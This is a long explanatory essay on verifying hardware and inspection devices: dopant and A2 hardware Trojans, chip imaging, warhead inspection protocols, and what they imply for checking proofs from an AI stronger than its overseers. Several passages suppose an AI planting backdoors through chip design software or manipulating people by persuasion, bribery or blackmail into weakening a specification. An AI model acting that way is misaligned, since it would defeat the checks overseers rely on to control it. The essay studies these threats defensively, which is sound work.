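A chip's transistors are tiny switches made of silicon. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to parts of the silicon. Some dopants supply mobile negative charges and others supply positive ones, and the arrangement of the two kinds makes the switch work. A few transistors form a logic gate, such as an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that swapping one kind of dopant for the other in parts of an inverter makes it output 1 whatever its input. The swap doesn't change the wires or the other layers that inspectors usually photograph.

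They applied the idea to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use this generator to make secret keys, and it should produce 128 unpredictable bits at a time. An attacker could reduce this to any smaller number by fixing some of the generator's stored bits. With 32 unpredictable bits, there are only about 4.3 billion possible keys, so an attacker could try them all. The output still passed the US standards agency's tests for randomness. The altered design also passed the chip's self-test, which runs the circuit on a fixed input and compares a checksum with the expected one.

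A random number generator suits this attack because nobody knows what its next output should be. A proof checker is a less suitable target because if doping made a comparison circuit always output "equal", nearly every program would fail at once. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that an attacker who only changes doping has to work with the existing circuits, which makes it hard to build a trigger that keeps the change dormant during tests.

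*Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* reports that an electron microscope or an ion beam can reveal these changes by distinguishing the two kinds of dopant, and demonstrates this on a chip made for the purpose. The extended version of the original paper (2014) had said that a special setup might do this, but that it would be impractical for a chip with millions of small transistors. It also noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

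### One extra gate

Yang and colleagues built a Trojan with a trigger and had it manufactured. Their attack, A2, adds a small circuit in the empty space of a finished layout. It works in three steps:

1. Each time a chosen wire changes between 0 and 1, the circuit takes a little charge from it and stores the charge in a capacitor.
2. The charge leaks away, so occasional changes have no lasting effect.
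3. If the wire changes many times in quick succession, the charge passes a threshold and the circuit overwrites one stored bit elsewhere on the chip.

The A2 circuit is analogue and counts with a gradually rising voltage instead of 0s and 1s. This makes it very small. A digital version of the same trigger needed 91 standard building blocks, while A2 needs as little as one gate. Software that simulates a chip as only 0s and 1s also can't show what A2 does.

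The bit that A2 overwrote records whether the running program has full control of the machine. Ordinary programs rarely change the wire's value, but a program written for the attack could change it rapidly and then take control. The attack circuit occupied less than 0.08 per cent of the chip and worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100°C. Five ordinary benchmark programs did not set it off, which is a small sample, but an attacker can simulate the programs that the chip is likely to run and choose a wire that they rarely change.

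A proof determines which calculations a checker performs and in what order, so a stronger prover could try to write one that makes the checker switch the wire rapidly. Full control of the machine would help a hostile proof script but not a proof file that the checker only reads. With a proof file, the attacker would have to overwrite something else, such as the result of a comparison. This would be hard to time because A2's trigger stays on for roughly one to five microseconds, which is 3,000 to 15,000 cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. Forcing every comparison to come out "equal" for that long would probably crash the checker. A more selective circuit could avoid this, but it would need more gates and be easier to find.

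Chip designers can try to leave an attacker no room to add a hidden circuit. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an exercise in which four teams, with 23 designers in all, tried to secure layouts for a modern manufacturing process while three experts attacked them. Even the best layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### Comparing chips with their design files

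A factory's customer can photograph a finished chip and compare it with the layout file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four real chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. The generations are named after a typical feature size in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* (2023) explains that the researchers couldn't alter existing chips, so they altered the design files instead. One team made ten changes for each chip. In some places, it replaced a working cell (a standard building block, such as a gate) in the file with harmless filler, so that the real chip looked as if a factory had added a cell. In others, it swapped in a different cell. A second team looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

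| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to examine one by one. Dust and debris caused some of them, since a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the smallest chip.

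The first team had placed its changes at random, which a real attacker would not do. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) uses the same images to examine which cells an attacker could swap unnoticed. It compares the positions of the vias, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. The score for two cells is the share of their dots that have no match when one cell is laid over the other. If the cells have 16 dots in total and 12 match, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the patterns are identical.

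With this method they found all 40 of the original changes. But they also found pairs of cells that do different things and score 0: one pair on the 90 nm chip, one on the 40 nm chip and five on the 28 nm chip. Most such pairs are opposites, such as a cell that passes its input on unchanged and another that inverts it. To show the danger, they altered the layout of a small open-source processor so that it treated every program as having full control. This took three exchanges in a 65 nm version and two in a 28 nm version, with no new wiring. They simulated these designs but did not manufacture them.

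A better microscope would help only up to a point, because the 28 nm cells themselves are more alike. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as features shrink further. They also found that designers can remedy it by leaving the confusable cells out of the chip. Leaving out nine types of cell made their 28 nm processor only 0.013 per cent larger. An attacker could still put one of those cells into the chip, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

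### Picking chips at random

To photograph the cells, Puschner and colleagues ground away the packaging and dissolved the silicon on the back of the chip. This leaves the chip unusable, so a verifier has to image some chips and run the checker on others. The verifier's trust in the second group depends on having chosen at random which chips to image.

Suppose a verifier buys 100 chips, images 10 and uses one of the other 90, and suppose that imaging always reveals an alteration. If the factory altered every chip, the first image exposes it. If it altered only one, the verifier has a 1 in 100 chance of using that chip, however many of the others it images. The attacker does best by altering about nine:

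```
chance that the 10 imaged chips include none of the 9    about 37%
chance of then using one of the 9, out of 90 left              10%
chance that the attack succeeds                         about 3.7%
```

If the verifier runs the checker on three of the remaining chips and requires all three to accept the proof, the attacker's best chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. Imaging ten of the 28 nm chips would take 15 days at the speed of the Bochum microscope.

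The attacker must not be able to predict the choice, so the verifier should make it after delivery, preferably by rolling dice rather than using a computer. Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could make a chip's random numbers predictable.

### Looking through the back of a working chip

The hardware engineer "bunnie" Huang (2023) introduced a way to inspect the actual chip that someone will use. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nm, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip while the chip is still on its circuit board. By 2024 Huang had a machine that scanned a whole chip in minutes (*IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*).

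The wavelength limits the detail in the images. On a 130 nm chip, they are good enough for a rough count of the gates. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, and Huang estimates that an inspector could rule out the addition of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits. The images don't show the wires between gates and wouldn't reveal a change in doping.

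Huang combines the images with an electrical test that factories already use. The tester loads a pattern of bits into the chip's flip-flops, lets the gates act on it and reads the result. On its own, this test is weak against an attacker, because an altered chip can detect the test and produce correct results until it ends. But the chip needs extra gates to do that, and the infrared images limit how many can be hidden. A2 would be hard to catch this way on a 22 nm chip, because A2's trigger is only about as big as one or two flip-flops.

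The method is better at ruling out large additions. Huang's example is a hidden block of memory where an attacker could store malicious code. Even the smallest such block is far larger than the finest detail visible in an infrared image. In 2026 Huang began selling a board with the Baochip-1x, a chip in a package designed for this kind of inspection. Halfacree reports in *Andrew "bunnie" Huang Opens Crowdfunding for the Radically Open Dabao Baochip-1x* that most of the source for the chip's logic is public. Huang intends the method for small security chips, not the fastest processors. A checker of a few hundred lines might run on a small chip, though it would be slow and could handle only proofs that fit in the available memory.

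### Chip design software

All these inspections compare a chip with its design. If the design itself contains the hidden circuit, the chip will match it perfectly.

Engineers write most of a chip's design in a language such as Verilog. A synthesis tool translates it into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them, and other tools then arrange the gates and wires on the chip. Just as a tampered compiler can add hidden code to a program, a tampered design tool could add a circuit that appears nowhere in the source. Dorschel and colleagues leave this attack out of their study and assume that the finished design has not been tampered with.

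Diverse double-compiling doesn't carry over easily, because two honest synthesis tools produce different netlists, and a netlist can't compile its own source to produce a file for comparison. Engineers instead check that a netlist behaves as the Verilog does. Here is a tiny example with two descriptions of the same circuit:

| a | b | "exactly one of a and b" | "(a or b) and not (a and b)" |
|---|---|---|---|
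| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree, so the circuits are equivalent. The table for a real circuit would have far too many rows to list. Engineers therefore connect the two versions to the same inputs and add a gate that outputs 1 if their outputs differ, an arrangement called a miter. An automated solver then looks for an input that produces a 1. If it reports that none exists, the verifier has to trust the solver or obtain a certificate like those in Philipp's project.

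The CakeML project took the more thorough approach of proving a processor correct. In 2019 its researchers presented Silver, a simple processor designed as a mathematical function in HOL4. They proved that this design carries out every instruction as Silver's manual says, and a tool translated the function into Verilog and produced a proof that the Verilog behaves the same way. Combined with the proof of CakeML's compiler, these proofs give a single theorem that connects a program's source code to the behaviour of the Verilog. The theorem therefore doesn't have to assume that Silver follows its manual.

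The researchers ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose gates the owner can configure after buying it. They configured it with the FPGA maker's software, which nobody had proved correct. Andreas Lööw, one of the researchers, later wrote a verified tool for part of that step. An FPGA makes an attack at the factory harder, because an attacker there can't know which gates will compare two numbers in a checker. But the proof does not cover the FPGA, and Silver is much slower than a commercial processor.

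### An AI-designed processor and its chain of checks

In August 2026 one researcher described a similar project that AI agents had carried out in five weeks. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed a group of agents, all versions of Claude, that produced a compiler, a small operating program and a processor. No person wrote any of the Verilog or reviewed any of the proofs. Three separate checkers, each built by a different agent, covered the hardware:

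| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | Design files generated in Lean | Lean's kernel |
| Those design files | The Verilog that the design tools read | Solver |
| That Verilog | The netlist | Solver, using a miter |

Lean's kernel could not check the last two links, because no public tool could translate arbitrary Verilog into Lean. The solver came from Yosys, a free package of chip design tools. LibreLane, the software that turned Hickey's Verilog into a layout, also normally uses Yosys for synthesis. A tampered copy of Yosys could therefore add a circuit and then report that nothing had changed. Using an unrelated solver for the check would remove this shared point of failure.

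The checkers disagreed twice during the project, and the agents traced both disagreements to individual bytes. This is some evidence that the checks were meaningful, though the agents, like Philipp's, all came from one family of models.

In the version submitted on 10 August, 614 of the processor's 902 flip-flops came from Verilog that agents had written directly, and the other 288 came from design files that Lean's kernel had checked. The solver can confirm that the netlist matches the agents' Verilog, but it would not detect a backdoor in the Verilog itself.

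By Hickey's count, the design tools also inserted about a quarter of the 11,212 logic cells in the revised layout, to fix timing and distribute the clock signal. Neither a person nor an agent wrote these cells, so they would be a natural place to hide something. Few designers publish such figures.

No chip existed yet when Hickey wrote. The design was due to share a production run with many other small projects, with delivery expected in May 2027. Even a perfect chain of proofs would cover the design only up to the file sent to the factory, so somebody would still have to compare the finished chips with that file.

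### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to make exported AI chips report their location, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Its announcement gave no technical evidence. A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He also opposed the American proposals, arguing that hackers could exploit any secret control.

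China could have proved its case by finding one such circuit, but Nvidia had no comparable way to prove that its chips contained none. It could have handed over the design files, but these are among its most valuable secrets, and China would still have had to confirm that the chips matched them. The H20 uses Nvidia's Hopper design, which covers 814 square millimetres. At the speed the Bochum microscope imaged the 28 nm chip, photographing one H20 would take about three and a half years, and the H20's features are much smaller than 28 nm. The inspection would destroy that chip and leave doubts about the rest. A remote shutdown could also depend on the chip's software, which Nvidia can update after the sale.

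Both sides' statements were hard to take at face value because Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and the Chinese government wanted companies there to buy Chinese chips.

Someone who only needs to check a proof can run the same proof file on an American processor and a Chinese one, and accept the proof only if it passes on both. Neither maker then has to prove that its chip is clean. This is easier than the problem facing a Chinese company with a data centre full of H20s, which needs those particular chips to keep working. Two rival countries are unlikely to have planted the same trigger, but an AI that had influenced the chip design software used in both could have done so.

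## Nuclear warhead inspection with devices neither side trusts

When one country inspects a rival's nuclear warheads, the inspector has to confirm that a sealed container really holds a warhead, usually by measuring the radiation coming out of it. A full measurement would reveal how the weapon is built, so the two countries have to rely on a single device that takes the measurement and reports only a verdict. Each country has reason to suspect that device. With a proof, each could run the check on its own computer, because nothing in the proof is secret.

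### Certification and authentication

The host, the country that owns the warhead, fears that the device will leak design secrets, and tries to rule this out in a process called certification. The inspector fears that somebody built the device to approve a fake, and examines it in a process called authentication. Kouzes and Fuller, in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, define authentication as assuring the inspector that the equipment is assembled and works as designed, and has no hidden features that would let the wrong material pass.

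Under two earlier treaties, INF and START, inspectors brought their own radiation equipment. For warheads, protecting secrets comes first, so the host has to supply the device, according to *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001). Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser told Princeton Engineering (*Vintage Apple computer system*, 2019) that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make a machine that "always gives you a green light".

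An information barrier protects the host. This combination of hardware, software and procedures keeps the measurement inside the device and releases only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The device can produce this result in two ways. The attribute method tests for agreed properties, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. The template method compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

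An inspector who saw the whole measurement could judge whether it looked plausible, but one who sees only a green light can't tell whether the device works or the light is simply wired to a battery. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues remark in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that a barrier that protects the host's secrets this well also hides from the inspector anything that could confirm the host's claim.

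### Who gets the device last

Either side could satisfy itself by building the device, or by examining it last and then keeping it locked up until the inspection. Both can't have it last. After the inspection, the host may also refuse to let the device leave, because its memory could contain secrets. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a procedure that avoids the conflict:

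1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Any left over go into storage under a joint seal, as spares.
4. The inspector's engineers examine the copy they took home for as long as they like.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy on site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

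The inspector takes home a copy that has never measured a warhead and so contains no secrets. The copy that does measure one stays at the host's site.

Suppose there are six copies, and the inspector uses one and studies one. The host does best by tampering with three:

```
chance that the copy in use is tampered with       3/6 = 50%
chance that the studied copy is then a clean one   3/5 = 60%
chance that the cheating succeeds                        30%
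```

That is a high chance of success, but the host also runs a 50 per cent risk that the inspector takes home a tampered copy. If the inspector studies four copies instead of one, the host's best chance falls to about 17 per cent. These figures assume that the inspector's engineers always find the tampering.

Random selection also depends on nobody altering the device after the draw. The copy for the inspection may sit for months in a host-controlled building far inside the host's country. MacArthur and colleagues say that random selection changes the problem instead of solving it, because the inspector has more time to examine the equipment but then has to make sure that the two copies stay identical. They suggest building the device from modules small enough to be cheaper to duplicate and easier to take home, but not so small that people lose track of them.

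Engineers also try to make the device easy to examine. Design rules by Geelhood (2001) call for little or no operating system, no unnecessary functions, and full documentation, including the source code and copies of the compilers. An inspector can use these to rebuild the program and compare it with the one on the device, but would also need an unrelated compiler to expose a backdoor like Thompson's.

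### The Trusted Radiation Identification System

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) between 1999 and 2001. It is a template device with two small computers in a welded steel case. The "red" computer handles the secret measurement, and the "black" one runs the keypad and display. A steel plate separates them, and they communicate by flashes of light through pinholes. While secrets are present, the red computer can send only numbered codes, each of which makes the black computer display a fixed message.

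The inspector checks the case with a scanner that induces small electric currents in the steel. Metal crystals form in a random pattern as a weld cools, so the scan identifies that particular case. It can also reveal a hole that somebody has drilled and repaired.

To check the software, the inspector types in a number, and the device calculates a hash, a short code that depends on that number and on every program in its memory. The inspector compares the code with one from an identical device whose software is known to be correct. The inspector chooses a new number each time so that the host can't store the right answer in advance. But because the device calculates its own hash, a tampered one could keep a clean copy of the software and calculate the hash from that, much as Thompson's altered disassembler hid the backdoor from its users. Inspectors can make this harder by leaving the device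 no spare memory.

The template needs protection too. Because it is secret, the inspector can't look at it to check whether it has been changed. The device therefore signs it digitally, and the signature would no longer match if anybody changed the template. The device makes the signing key from two random numbers, one from each side, so neither side can work out the key alone.

*Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2010), by a later Sandia team, reports gaps in this design. The electronics that sorted the radiation readings were outside the protected case. Another chip held configuration data that the hash did not cover, so somebody could have changed its behaviour without changing the code the inspector saw. Scanning the case also took about 20 minutes. The new version moved the sorting electronics inside. The team also tried a faster inspection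 that heats the case with a flash and photographs the result. In a test plate, this method found all but the smallest of the repaired holes.

Including the extra chip's contents in the hash was one of the hardest parts of the project. The manufacturer's software could read the chip, but it was proprietary and too difficult to authenticate, so the team had to write a replacement. The chip also returned its data in a layout that varied from one address to the next.

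### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first joint project of this kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They swapped roles for the first exercises, so Norway played a nuclear power called Torland and Britain sent the inspectors. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that these inspectors carried out the first field test of two jointly designed information barriers in June 2009. The prototypes tested for radioactive cobalt as a stand-in for weapons material.

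Norway was the inspector in the next exercise, held in December 2010 at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two countries, says security rules kept the inspectors from seeing plans of the building or learning how the warhead containers were made. They couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on such a container, or rule out that something in the building might fool the detector. Both countries had designed the detector together, but it was of limited use to inspectors who knew so little about the site, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

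The two countries then built a better device, which reports whether the ratio of one type of plutonium to another is above an agreed threshold. They tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and on internationally recognised standard samples in 2014. They also wrote its software twice, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which is fairly easy to read but needs a compiler. The other was in assembly language, which is harder to read, but each line corresponds closely to a machine instruction. People who write proof checkers face the same choice between source code that is easy to read and code that doesn't require trusting a compiler.

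Norway and the United Kingdom call the device a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in a real inspection. Authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it proved elaborate and slow. They concluded that an inspection system must combine many measures, each of which may be weak alone.

Britain and the United States had an easier task because a 1958 agreement lets them share nuclear secrets, so a device that leaked secrets would do no harm. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) reviewed their first 15 years of joint work, which included measurements on real warheads. It judged warhead inspection technically feasible but listed remaining gaps, including how to confirm that data are genuine.

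### An inspection device built from an Apple IIe

By 2019, after about 30 years of research, nobody had demonstrated a device that a host would allow near a secret object and whose result an inspector would believe. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Designers had praised simplicity but mostly used complicated parts:

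| Device | Main processor | Speed | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US system for a joint project with Russia | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| Second version of TRIS | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | DOS |
| UK–Norway device | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom software |
| Princeton's first device | Xilinx Zynq | 866 MHz | Linux |
| Princeton's second device | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe built-in software |

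The 6502, in the last row, is a 1970s processor used in early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Hobbyists have photographed the whole chip and worked out its circuit diagram, and one project built a working copy out of individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser think no other processor may be as well understood at this level.

They built their device around an Apple IIe from the early 1980s and a standard radiation detector. When a gamma ray hits the detector's crystal, the detector produces a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. One of two circuit cards that they designed turns each pulse into a number from 0 to 255. The computer counts 262,144 pulses, which takes two to three minutes, sorts them by energy into 12 groups, and compares the groups with the template:

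```
score = the sum, over the 12 groups, of
        (measured count − template count)² / template count
```

If the template has 1,000 counts in one group and the device measures 1,030, that group adds 30² / 1,000 = 0.9 to the score. If the device measures 1,200, the group adds 40. An object passes if its total score is below an agreed limit, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their tests.

They used a small cobalt source to stand in for a genuine warhead and added a weak caesium source to represent a fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores fell into clearly separate ranges. The recorded spectrum was practically the same as one from modern equipment. The test showed that a 6502 is fast enough for the job, but it used no plutonium or uranium and did not include an opponent trying to cheat.

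The program is about 4,000 bytes long, so it contains at most 4,000 machine instructions. The program is about the size of the small checker in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, so a patient person could compare it with its source by hand.

### What the age of a chip proves

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons for trusting such an old processor. First, it is thousands or even millions of times less capable than a modern one, which leaves little room for hidden functions. Second, it is implausible that somebody in the 1970s planted a flaw that would defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed, and that nobody noticed the flaw for over 40 years.

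The second reason is unusual because it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at finding backdoors. An inspector who examines a modern chip and finds nothing learns only that any backdoor was too well hidden for that inspector. An old chip's age is evidence against even a backdoor that nobody could find, because it makes it less likely that anyone had a reason to plant one. Both sides can also rely on the chip's age at once, so they don't have to compete to examine the chip last. An old second compiler has the same advantage in Wheeler's test.

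The argument works only if the chip is old. Factories still make the 6502, so somebody could put a new, altered chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age directly, or to compare the chip with the known design using X-rays, which might avoid the destructive imaging that modern chips need. The comparison should also be far easier than for a modern chip, because the 6502's features are about 8,000 nanometres across and it has only a few thousand transistors.

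The chip's age is no reason to trust the newer parts around it. The program and both circuit cards were new, and one card used a ready-made power module. The cards' designs are public, but each side would still have to check that the cards matched them. Even an old chip could also contain an honest mistake that somebody later learns to exploit.

### Measuring with bubbles

An inspection could also avoid recording the secret, as Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

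Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups. Alice wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. If each cup holds 37, she secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, and Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket. Both buckets then contain 100 marbles, the total Bob would have expected whatever number the cups held.

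If the second cup has only 30 marbles, Alice needs a bucket with 70 to hide the difference. But she has to fill the buckets before Bob chooses:

| Bob's choice | First bucket (63) | Second bucket (70) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cup into first bucket | 63 + 37 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 | Alice gets away with it |
| First cup into second bucket | 63 + 30 = 93 | 70 + 37 = 107 | Bob catches her |

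She has a 1 in 2 chance of fooling him once and a 1 in 32 chance of fooling him five times in a row. In their slides, Glaser and Goldston (2015) give a corresponding figure of 95 per cent confidence after five rounds of a warhead inspection.

In the warhead version, the cups are a genuine warhead and the object under inspection, and the marbles are neutrons that pass through them. The buckets are detectors filled with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The host secretly exposes each detector in advance, so that it already contains the bubbles that a genuine warhead would prevent by blocking neutrons. The inspector then chooses which set of detectors to use with which object. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up with about the same number of bubbles, as if nothing had been in the way.

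This changes the argument over who gets the device last, because the result contains no secret if the host hasn't cheated. The host can therefore let the inspector test the detectors afterwards. The detectors contain no electronics in which either side could hide a switch or a transmitter. The inspector can also take some unused detectors home, and both sides measure the neutron beam with their own instruments.

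Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried the method on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes under a cover. They used seven detectors and added up ten exposures, aiming for about 1,200 bubbles in each detector. The matching pattern gave a flat result. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one produced obvious differences. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. Random variation had about a 1 in 77 chance of producing that result, and the researchers recommended a stricter test or more repetitions for differences this small.

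They also worked out the odds for a host who presents one genuine warhead and nine fakes, with one set of detectors prepared for the genuine warhead and nine for the fakes. They assumed that a mismatch between object and detectors escapes notice 10 per cent of the time:

```
every object gets the matching detectors              10%
mismatch that escapes notice        90% × 10%    =     9%
chance that the host gets away with it                19%
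```

Researchers at Sandia, with one from Los Alamos, examined the 2014 proposal in a one-day exercise. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015), they praise the inspector's last-minute choice, which could also work with other kinds of detector. But the method shows only that the objects match, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector therefore needs one warhead known to be genuine, perhaps taken from a missile on duty.

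The protection for secrets is also more fragile than in mathematics. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a related conference paper by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that a failed test reveals part of the pattern the host put in the detectors. If the neutron source didn't switch on, the inspector would see the whole pattern. Even slight misalignment could reveal a little of it in each test. An honest host could lose secrets by accident, so it might resist repeating the test as often as the inspector needs.

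Counting the bubbles may also bring electronics back into the inspection. Philippe and colleagues counted bubbles in photographs and corrected for those hidden behind others, which the researchers at Sandia thought might be hard to do without a computer. But the computer would process only images of the final bubbles, which contain no secret if the host is honest, so each side could check the count.

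### Facing an opponent with more skill

People checking an AI's proofs have a big advantage over a warhead inspector because a proof usually contains nothing its author has to hide. The checker therefore needs no certification or information barrier. People can build it themselves, keep it in their own building, and look at every step it takes. The AI has no right to examine the checker last, or at all.

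People examining a proof checker that a more capable AI may have shaped are at a greater disadvantage in skill than warhead inspectors. American and Russian engineers, or British and Norwegian ones, could expect to understand each other's equipment given enough time. MacArthur and colleagues write that the value of random selection depends on the inspector's ability, real or perceived, to validate a copy completely with enough time and access. They even thought that a device's complexity had become less important than its size, because an inspector could take a small device home and reverse-engineer it. Complexity matters again against a more capable AI. If the AI had altered all six copies in a way that people couldn't detect, they would study one, find nothing and use another with the same alteration.

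Joint design has a similar weakness. It reassures both sides because each has engineers who can recognise a suspicious choice and veto it. But people designing a checker with an AI might approve a choice whose consequences only the AI understood. MacArthur and colleagues also assumed that both countries were committed to the agreement, "officially and unofficially". People who check an AI's proofs because they don't trust it can't safely assume the same of the AI.

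Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust in the other side's intentions from confidence in one's own ability to notice cheating. Two countries can have plenty of confidence with little trust, but people facing a stronger AI may have little of either.

The inspector's last-minute choice depends less on skill, because even a very capable opponent can't predict a fair dice roll. A false proof that relies on a backdoor can pass only a checker with that backdoor, just as a fake warhead can pass only detectors prepared for it. If one checker in ten has the backdoor and people pick one at random after the proof arrives, it has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. But they would do better to run all ten and accept the proof only if every checker does. A warhead inspector can't easily do the same, because each measurement takes time and risks a leak.

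An old processor offers the same kind of protection against an AI as against a country. No current AI system could have influenced a chip made in 1980. A small checker might fit on a 6502, but it could handle only small proofs. A modern processor takes about five hours to check the main text of the Kepler proof. A processor a thousand times slower would take about seven months, and one a million times slower would take 570 years. The 6502 can also address only 64 kilobytes of memory directly, so the checker would have to read the proof in small pieces and keep very little of it in memory at a time.

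## What an agreement with an AI enforced by proofs would still have to trust

An inspector has to measure a warhead because no proof can show what is inside a sealed container. Software can be checked by proof, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to control AI systems far more capable than people. An AI could write any code, but computers would run the code only if it came with a proof that it met terms people had set.

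The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Under this scheme, anyone who wants to run a program on somebody else's computer sends a proof that the program obeys the owner's safety rule, as Keel's users do inside Linux. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same check in AI chips, drones and machines that make DNA.

### The argument, premise by premise

If all five premises are true, a weaker party can enforce an agreement with a stronger one without knowing what the stronger party wants or how it thinks.

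| Premise | What it concerns | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No mind can prove a falsehood in a sound system | The logic | The axioms contradict each other |
| Checking a proof is cheap | Computing resources | The proof is too large for the verifier's machines |
| The checker is small enough for people to write and understand | The implementation | The checker has a soundness bug, or a compiler altered it |
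| People can state their terms formally | The specification | The terms allow something harmful |
| The hardware runs only what the checker accepts | The physical device | Somebody altered the chip or bypassed it |

The premise about falsehoods is the most secure, and the only one about the logic. Tegmark and Omohundro write that even the most powerful AI "can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem". That is true, but people never observe directly that a proof exists, only that a program printed "accepted". Two checkers accepted something in Kumar's Collatz file that was not a proof, so the file does not contradict the premise.

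Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Metamath program as the small checker. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. They set a rule that AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker". Lean's developers have since moved away from that rule by including con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote.

No equivalent rule covers the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write it with help from an advanced AI, which would make sure nothing is missing. But they also expect such systems to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. An AI barred from touching the checker could get much the same result by persuading people to leave out one line of the specification.

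They also argue that proof is the only route to guaranteed control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable AI may find it. This is right in principle, because a proof could list every state. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with nearly 2,500 digits, so a proof may exist but be too long to find or store. A system with no known proof may therefore still be safe, though nobody can yet rule out an attack.

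### From programs to the physical world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), describes a broader family of such proposals. Each has a safety specification, a verifier that produces a proof certificate, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. They need the world model because a rule such as "never make a dangerous virus" is about human bodies as well as programs.

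Critics of the approach doubt that anyone can build such a model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified bacterium. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and an illness can last for years. A proof about a crude model could be correct and still establish little about the illness.

The owner of a DNA machine, like the owner of a chip, would have to find out whether it matches the design in the proof. Someone using an AI over the internet can't even tell whether the program that answers is the one in the proof.

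Supporters reply that people can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to prove things about arbitrary ones. This is a good answer for a lock or a motor controller, but a much weaker one for a virus, because its effects depend on the human body, which nobody can redesign to make the proof easier.

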